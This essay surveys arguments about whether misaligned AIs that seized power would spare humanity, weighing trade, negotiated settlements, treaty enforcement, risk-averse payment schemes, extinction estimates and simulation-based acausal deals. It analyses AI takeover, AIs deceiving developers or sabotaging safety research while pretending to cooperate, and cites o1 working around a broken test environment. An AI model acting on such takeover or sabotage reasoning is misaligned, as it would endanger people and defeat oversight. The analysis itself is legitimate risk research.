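Once machines could do every job, people might still be worth trading with. Economists have known since the early nineteenth century that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI with its robots, or a person working alone, can spend a day on either of two tasks:

| | Circuit boards made in a day | Repairs done in a day |
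|---|---|---|
| AI with its robots | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is a hundred times better at making boards and ten times better at repairs. But it could make five boards in the time it takes to do one repair, while the person could make only half a board in the time they take to do one. If they trade two boards for each repair, the person can do two repairs in a day and get four boards, instead of making one. The AI gives up four boards for repairs that would have taken it as long as making ten. The person has a comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides gain from the trade.

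This doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a day's food and shelter costs three boards, so the person can live on four. Then the AI improves its robots so that they can do 100 repairs a day, and each repair costs it one board. It will now pay at most two boards for the person's day of work. Both can still gain from trade, since anything above one board is more than the person could make alone, but two boards isn't enough to live on. The cost of living may also rise, because food takes land and energy that machines could use for something more profitable.

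Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull as much as before, but engines had made their work worth less than it cost to keep them.

Unlike horses, however, people own property. If humanity's share of all wealth fell to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, people would together have ten times as much as they have now, without working. Many people own almost nothing, so they would need a share of other people's wealth. Everyone would also depend on the AIs continuing to respect human property once they no longer needed human labour.

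Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but it gives an AI with enough hard power no reason to trade rather than take what it wants. In the first version of the example, the AI gains six boards a day from dealing with the person. If it could make fifty boards a day with the land and energy that keep the person alive, it would gain far more by seizing them, unless doing so was risky or took a lot of resources.

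People could also sell information to an AI. guive's *The case for AI property rights* points out that the most important data for today's leading AIs are text that people wrote on the internet and training material from specialist suppliers. An AI working in isolation can discover new facts about chess but not about geography. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could improve itself very quickly in isolation, but a weak reason to expect it to keep people alive for good, since machines with sensors could study geography too, and text remains readable after its authors die.

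### Law and negotiated settlement

Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize writers who called Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, thinks AIs could have good reasons to respect human property even if they didn't share human values. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people or escape. An AI that wanted paperclips, for instance, could get a job and buy them. Barnett argues that war is risky and destroys things both sides value, so rational opponents who understood each other's strength would usually do better to negotiate. Humans could live on their savings, investments and public pensions, protected by the same laws the AIs relied on.

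A simple calculation shows how much such a settlement might leave for humans. Call everything in dispute 1, let p be the AI's chance of winning a war, and let c be what the war would cost it. Fighting is worth p − c to the AI, so humans can keep at most

1 − p + c.

If the AI has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, it should accept any deal that leaves humans up to 60%. If it has a 99% chance and would lose a hundredth, it should accept only deals that leave humans 2% or less. So even a very powerful AI has reason to negotiate, but the terms get worse for humans as its power grows, and people who need more than the AI is willing to leave them would die even under a peace deal.

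In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose changing these incentives in advance by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would have more to gain from continuing to trade than from attacking. They admit that such rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict might still break out.

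The argument for trade is strongest while human work is valuable. Suppose trade with humans is worth one unit a year to an AI, and the AI values each year's gain 10% less than the previous year's. All the trade from now on is then worth ten units. An AI that could seize eight units by attacking, but would lose the trade, would do better to keep trading. If the value of human work fell by half, the trade would be worth only five units, and the AI would do better to attack.

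The blogger guive notices that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour, and offers a reason for peace that doesn't depend on this assumption. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and would easily win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. According to guive, the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have similar reasons to protect human owners, even those who were of no use to them, because each AI would fear that its own property might be taken next.

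The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The American government made treaties with the Cherokee but drove them from their land in the 1830s. In guive's view this was a mistake, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and made later wars worse. That may be so, but the Cherokee still lost their land, and the settlers who took it went on respecting one another's property. A group can evidently rob outsiders without losing confidence in its own laws, and AIs might likewise treat humans as outsiders.

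The colonisation of Tasmania is guive's most plausible example of a total seizure that made sense for those who carried it out. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, had far simpler technology than the Europeans and had no authorities the Europeans could negotiate with. From such cases, guive concludes that AIs would be most likely to rob humans if a separate and extremely powerful AI society appeared suddenly, and least likely to if many kinds of AI gradually joined human organisations under shared laws, just as the same laws cover Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach.

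### Who would enforce a deal

The argument from property rights fails if only one AI matters, as guive acknowledges, because a single ruler doesn't need to worry about being robbed next. It also fails if AIs can cooperate so well that they no longer need property law. They could do this with a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* is an example. One party might hide a flaw in the design, or might not understand the design well enough to find a flaw hidden by another. But humans would be the party least able to inspect it, so these problems shouldn't reassure them.

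People who signed a deal directly with a superintelligence would be in an even weaker position. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post on Buterin, Thane Ruthenis argued that even mathematical proof wouldn't help people verify the AI's promises, because the AI could design a tool to exploit errors in the proof-checking software or predictable mistakes in how humans understood what the tool did.

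Ruthenis is probably too confident that such tricks would always work, because people could use simple checkers they had written and tested before the AI existed. But even a perfect check would show only what the AI intends now. If its power keeps growing, it may later find that breaking the agreement is safe, and something other than its promise must then restrain it. A human court can punish a company because the state is stronger than the company, but a court that depended on AI police could not punish the AIs that supplied them. Barnett's settlement therefore needs several AIs with roughly equal power and separate interests, which would enforce the law against each other and treat an attack on human property as a threat to their own. The law would protect only AIs if they preferred to divide the humans' property among themselves, as Lukas Finnveden expects misaligned AIs to do.

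The AI would have to trust humans too, since they might promise it payment and then delete it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a Forethought paper, suggests making this easier by training AIs to prefer a small, likely payment to a large, uncertain prize. An AI that cared equally about every extra dollar, and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would turn down any offer of less than half the universe. It would also have little reason to believe anyone who offered that much. The paper instead recommends training AIs to value wealth w roughly according to

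u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a higher α makes the AI more cautious. Extra money is then worth less and less, and even the whole universe can't be worth more than 1. Suppose α is 0.01, the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it as promised. Rebellion is worth 0.5, and an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The offer is better once x reaches about $394. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day. With α ten thousand times smaller, the price rises to about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence.

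An AI that is too risk-averse, with too high an α, would rather steal ten dollars with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come. Developers would also have to instil the right attitude to risk in an AI whose other aims they had failed to control. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that this is easier than giving an AI good values, because a wide range of attitudes would work and trainers can easily tell which choices to reward.

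The plan can't restrain an AI that is almost certain it would win, because humans can't convince it that they are more likely to pay than it is to win. The plan relies on making a deal with weaker AIs first, paying them to reveal that they are misaligned or to help make their successors safe. Ruthenis's objection applies less to such a deal than to a permanent peace treaty. If an AI confesses that its aims are not what its developers intended, the developers can investigate at once, and the AI can't take the information back when it becomes stronger. Paying for safety research is riskier, because an AI that was only pretending to cooperate could give the developers a method with a flaw they wouldn't find until they depended on it.

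## Whether an AI would spare humans because it costs so little

An AI that no longer needed human workers and had nothing to gain by trading with people might still leave them alive, because doing so would use so few of its resources. Its choice would depend on what it wants and on whether anyone else would offer it something in return for sparing them.

### How industry could kill people by accident

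Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people but could use the materials and energy around them. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning all the living matter on a square metre of land would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. An AI could use that energy to launch its space probes sooner and reach a few galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range as the universe expands.

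People often object that space contains far more energy than the Earth does. Soares answers that the AI could take both. It would burn the biosphere as long as doing so produced more energy than it used, however much the AI was also collecting elsewhere. Even if the AI left the Earth alone, surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would kill people because the Earth would freeze.

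In his comment on the essay, Paul Christiano says humans would more likely die because fast-growing industry wrecks the climate. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose a machine economy started at humanity's present consumption, ran on nuclear fusion and doubled every year. Its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in less than thirteen years, raising the average temperature by around 50°C. If the economy doubled every month, this would take about a year.

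### The price of a month's delay

Christiano complained that Soares had not put numbers on what the AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that the AI would get between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. The fuel in the biosphere hardly matters. If Soares's figure is right, it contains about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in ten days. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

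Delay would set the AI back much more. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt describes how an AI could keep the delay short. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, slow down while it moved people into them, and then resume. He thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year.

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in sixty billion. If alien civilisations were also expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay might lose as much as one part in a hundred million, or just under a billionth per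 month. Greenblatt's claim that an AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the reachable universe by sparing humans is therefore reasonable, at least for an AI that doesn't mind waiting.

Christiano concludes that, because keeping humans alive would take so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the resources at stake. An AI that cared slightly, in this sense, would be willing to use a tiny share of all resources, such as a billionth, to keep humans alive. People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, which is only about $100 a year, on protecting nature or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that made it.

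One weakness of the comparison with humanity is that a million copies of one AI might vary far less than a million people. Among eight billion people, somebody will care about almost anything, and one enthusiast can pay the whole $100. If the original AI doesn't care about humans, perhaps none of its copies will.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his notes, Greenblatt uses these considerations to forecast what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. Changing people into someone very different without their consent counts as killing them, but making digital copies of them with their consent does not.

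He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them for it. But he also sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough:

- The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would cost it far more than a millionth of what it values.
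- Several AIs might be racing one another and be unable to agree to slow down.
- The AI might simply never get round to it, since human organisations almost never look after their tiniest priorities well.

Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then adjusts for two hopeful possibilities. He sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to human survival, which would overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

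| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| Aims that specifically involve killing or harming humans | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

The second cause is unlikely, but it is possible because humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it might pick up a strange and specific wish about them. Adding the three figures gives 24%, and treating them as independent gives about 22%. Greenblatt rounds the result to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about half of humanity.

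The forecast depends heavily on the initial 85%. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at only about 35%. He gave a 75% chance that others would offer the AI enough in return, if it was open to such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions held, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. But he says they are correlated, and the conditions might not hold.

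If nobody paid, the chance of a motive would fall to 35%. With the same 20% risk that the motive wasn't enough, the AIs would protect people from industrial expansion in only 28% of takeovers. So most of the estimated chance of protection depends on payment, which is a much stranger idea than kindness. Greenblatt was somewhat less optimistic by the time of the later comment, and put the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%.

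### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) asks what it would cost an AI to leave a hole in its Dyson sphere so that light could still reach the Earth. If R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the Earth intercepts this fraction of the Sun's light:

(R/2d)² = (6,400 km / 300 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

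That is less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because it is a small part of his fortune.

Yudkowsky stresses that he is replying only to the argument that superintelligences will leave people alone because the solar system is so big. Its size means an AI would give up only a small share of its resources by sparing people, but that doesn't give the AI a reason to spare them. An AI that did want to keep people alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

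Christiano and Greenblatt can accept all of this, because they think the AI probably would have a reason to spare humans. Rich people do pay for things they care about. Arnault's family and company, for example, pledged 200 million euros to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. The question is whether an AI would care about human survival.

Yudkowsky also argues that even if Arnault gave $77 to one random project after another, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and there are far more possible projects than that. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to help any particular group by chance. But humans would not be a random choice, because they built the AI and wrote much of what it learned from.

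He also doubts that an AI would be content with less than all of the sunlight. Companies train AIs to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence. In a 2024 hacking test, the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack failed to start, so the model found a way to launch it and make it output the answer. A company that accidentally built an unambitious AI would probably go on to build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might create a hard-working successor, since that could be the easiest way to get things done. These arguments support the forecast of rapid expansion, but a persistent AI could still have human survival among its aims.

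### Caring in the wrong way

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why. They doubt that AIs will pick up a preference for every concept in their training data, since doing so looks like a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect a bad outcome even if an AI did come to value "free people getting what they want" and spent a billionth of the universe on it.

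One problem is that the AI's other preferences would interfere. People who love nature might want to change it if they could, for instance by giving an anaesthetic to animals that insect larvae are eating alive. An AI that liked humans might want to change them too. The phrase is also vague. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

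In his exchange with Christiano, Soares said it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something similar to humans. But if the AI replaced people with an improved imitation, he would count that as killing them. So he and Christiano disagree less about whether an AI would care at all about something like humans than about whether it would care about the people who are alive now.

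Greenblatt suggests that an AI might respect the wishes of intelligent beings that already exist, at least when doing so takes almost none of its resources. This is simpler than a plan for human happiness. He asks whether humans would kill a planet of aliens who wanted to stay as they were, just to turn the planet into computers. He thinks most humans wouldn't, even if some other use of the planet would be worth more.

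One commenter replied by imagining a planet of aliens whose conventional morality told them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to intervene, so human respect for others' wishes has limits. Another commenter accused Greenblatt of generalising from a single species. This is fair, but an AI trained on human writing is more closely related to humans than a mind that evolved elsewhere. Developers can already train models to be considerate, but nobody knows whether a model would stay considerate once it could redesign itself.

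Still, Greenblatt's version would be easier to achieve than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. An AI mainly needs to recognise people and notice what they object to in order to leave them alone, whereas it would need to understand a great deal about what is good for them to make their lives go well. The difficulty is making the AI want to leave people alone, and making sure it has no stronger wish to do something else with them.

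### Peaches, apples and galaxies

Another commenter argued that Greenblatt had confused caring about something a little with devoting a small share of one's resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, and still kill them because it wanted what it could build with an extra galaxy more.

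Greenblatt replied that an AI cares slightly, in his sense, only if it would give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans, however much it turned out to own. To compare the two kinds of preference mathematically, let R be everything the AI could eventually own, c the fraction of R that sparing humans would take, and v how much the AI values human survival.

| What the AI values | It spares humans if |
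|---|---|
| Resources only | Never, even if c is tiny |
| Resources, each unit equally, plus a fixed amount v for human survival | v > c × R |
| The logarithm of its resources, plus v for human survival | v > c (approximately) |

In the second row, the AI compares human survival with an amount of resources. By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars if the galaxy is the size of ours. An AI that would give up a million stars to save humanity would still kill everyone to avoid the delay. In the third row, the size of the universe makes no difference, because each extra galaxy is worth less to an AI that already has many. An AI that put a weight of a billionth on human survival would give up as much as about a billionth of its resources to save humanity.

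Yudkowsky's argument about Arnault fits the first row, and the commenter's argument about peaches fits the second. The slight caring Greenblatt describes resembles the third, though he says it doesn't depend on diminishing returns. An AI could also follow a rule against killing existing people without comparing human lives with galaxies, and following it would take few of the AI's resources. Greenblatt points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

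A critic in the same discussion thought it absurd that a superintelligence would share this human insensitivity to large numbers, because the insensitivity would make it worse at many other tasks. It wouldn't obviously do so, since an AI can calculate perfectly well and still not want ten times as much of everything. But Greenblatt's argument requires the AI to have a particular kind of preferences, and he has no evidence about which kind training will produce. A 35% chance is a more defensible guess than near-certainty either way.

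### Whether competition would remove slight caring

If many AIs compete, those that use nothing on humans will have slightly more left for growth, so one might expect them to replace the others over time. How quickly this happens depends on how sparing humans reduces an AI's resources. An AI that gave up a billionth of its industry at each doubling would, after a thousand doublings, be only about a millionth smaller than a rival that gave up nothing, so competition would hardly matter in this case.

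A delay at the start is much more dangerous for the AI. If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month ends up with half as much industry as a rival that doesn't. This is why Greenblatt lists an industrial race among the cases in which a small motive to spare humans wouldn't be enough.

The AIs could avoid the problem by all agreeing to pause. If they could enforce agreements as well as the AIs in *AI 2027* do, even one AI that cared slightly about humans might persuade the rest, since they would lose so little as a group by pausing.

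### Payment from other worlds

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Whoever offered the reward would not have to be on Earth, or even able to send a message. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tells a hostile AI that it has several practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. Matolcsi, who traces one version of the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, sets out a specific offer.

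Suppose that humans somewhere build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the universe. They could then run many realistic simulations of civilisations about to build advanced AI, and watch what each misaligned AI did after taking over its simulated world. If an AI let the simulated humans live freely, the humans running the simulation would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Otherwise, they would give it at most a computer to run on.

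Now suppose a misaligned AI takes over the real Earth. It can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it gives to being in one that pays. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is in such a simulation and costs it one planet if it isn't, so it should spare them if

10q > 1 − q,

which means that q must be more than 1/11, or about 9%. The delay might cost the AI much more than one planet, but the payers could raise their offer to match. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute for them to spend one ten-millionth of their resources, which is ten times his highest figure for the cost of a year's delay.

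A mature superintelligence might work out that it was in the real universe, especially once it had colonised more of space than anyone would bother to simulate. The offer therefore requires the AI to change its own aims early, so that it can never harm humans later. But an AI may not be able to do that reliably at that stage. In the Sable story, the AI takes until its third year to understand itself well enough to do it.

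Matolcsi sees this arrangement as a form of acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by acting on predictions of what the other would do. Humans who succeed in one world give planets to the kind of AI that would have spared humans in another. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, gains more overall by sparing humans. Despite the word "bamboozle" in his title, he says there is no trick, because luckier humans really would give up planets to save less lucky ones.

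Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, thinks the trade might work, but he considers the simulations a distraction and thinks it is unwise to try to fool a young superintelligence. Matolcsi wants to keep the simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason about acausal trade the way theorists expect, but might still respond to a simple fear that somebody is watching.

### Who would pay

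Soares had already argued against several versions of this hope. He saw no reason to expect that whoever ran a simulation would reward kindness to humans rather than something else. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a successful humanity would have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in history, so an AI would probably think of them first. This is plausible, but if many kinds of simulators wanted different things, the AI might ignore them all.

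Soares also doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. If humanity fails in this branch, he argued, people very like us probably fail in almost all the others too. If success would have taken 75 lucky quantum events, each with a 50% chance, the successful branches make up only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they would struggle to buy a single star for each world that failed.

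Greenblatt and Matolcsi replied that a figure as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ made little sense over several decades, because tiny random events decide which children are conceived. If Soares is 35 and his work lowers the risk of takeover by just one in ten billion, then a single lucky event 35 years ago changed humanity's chances by far more than that. Soares agreed that his figure was much more likely to be right over years than over decades.

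Going further back adds more survivors, but also more failed worlds that need their help. The survivors might have to choose among countless doomed civilisations, most nothing like ours. Soares first thought this would make the trade fail. After a private discussion with Matolcsi about a possible bet, he withdrew part of his objection and accepted that the trade could be worthwhile for an AI. He still thought the scheme amounted to an AI selling humans to aliens, and that the result was more likely to be strange than pleasant.

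Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could reward young AIs for ignoring humans, and if it was far more likely to win than humanity, it would have far more resources to offer. He expected the outcome to resemble ordinary bargaining, in which humans get a share roughly proportional to their original chance of winning. Greenblatt answered that this might be enough, because a share of one in a hundred million would probably keep people alive. Matolcsi added that an AI that valued every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to keep another, while some people would gladly give up ten to save the Earth.

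Those people would have to keep their word. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has worked on the theory behind such trades, said in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that nobody today can bind their distant future self. A child might promise to spend any future fortune on comic books, but the adult would ignore the promise. Matolcsi thought the adult might well honour it if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai doubted that people who wanted to use every galaxy for some moral purpose would consider even that share small.

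The argument can still work if the AI doubts that the simulators will give it the planets. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will hand over all ten as promised, the ten planets are worth only five to it, and q must exceed 1/6 instead of 1/11. The more serious weakness is that nobody knows what q would be, because nobody has any evidence about how many civilisations succeed, how many simulations they run or what they want from those simulations.

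Matolcsi also lists cases in which his offer would fail whatever the value of q. An AI might refuse to give up a real planet for hypothetical simulators, as many shrewd humans would. It might want things so terrible that decent people would refuse to provide them. And the offer would do little to prevent violence during the takeover, because an AI in a hurry would give up a reward of a few planets for a better chance of winning the universe.

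An AI could also expect to meet aliens in this universe and save something to sell them. This requires only buyers who care about extinct civilisations or are curious about them, not simulations or a theory of acausal trade. But the AI might not have to keep anyone alive, because it could scan people's brains, as Consensus-1 does, and wait for an offer. One commenter argued that stored copies would be the better investment because they would appeal to more kinds of buyer. Greenblatt thought buyers would more likely want to give people what those people wanted, which for most would mean staying physically alive.

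### What people might be left with

In his notes, Greenblatt estimates that sparing people as digital copies would take the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of the total or even less. Keeping them physically alive would take more, and keeping the Earth intact would take more still, though probably under a billionth. He later said that copying people would cause about as much delay as moving them into shelters, since the AI would have to reach everyone either way. The choice between copies and shelters might therefore depend less on the resources and time required than on what the AI, or whoever was compensating it, wanted.

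Many people would not count all of these outcomes as survival. One commenter thought that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens who want them for a zoo. Greenblatt agrees that a copy nobody ever runs is dead, but he finds it harder to classify someone who was copied by an AI without permission and later approved. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine digital humans in an isolated cluster of computers, where the first to master the system become dictators until the stars burn out.

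People in shelters would at least still have their bodies, but their living conditions would depend entirely on machines they didn't control. Outside, the oceans might have boiled and everything else might be dead. The people might not have to stay in the shelters forever. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI would lose almost nothing by giving humans a whole star a few decades later, compared with what it would lose from the initial delay.

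To keep the Earth as it is, the AI would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt thinks this would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one. Carl Shulman argued in his exchange with Soares that the possibility of an AI sparing humans matters to most people, who care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who owns distant galaxies. He therefore thought campaigners should not tell people that death is almost certain unless they have good grounds for saying so. Soares cares more about the galaxies, and he regards their loss as a catastrophe even if everyone on Earth survives.

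Under Matolcsi's offer, the AI would leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years and interfere only when they are about to destroy themselves. People could still raise children, start businesses and hold elections, but they could not build another superintelligence, and their elections could not change what the AI did with the rest of the universe.
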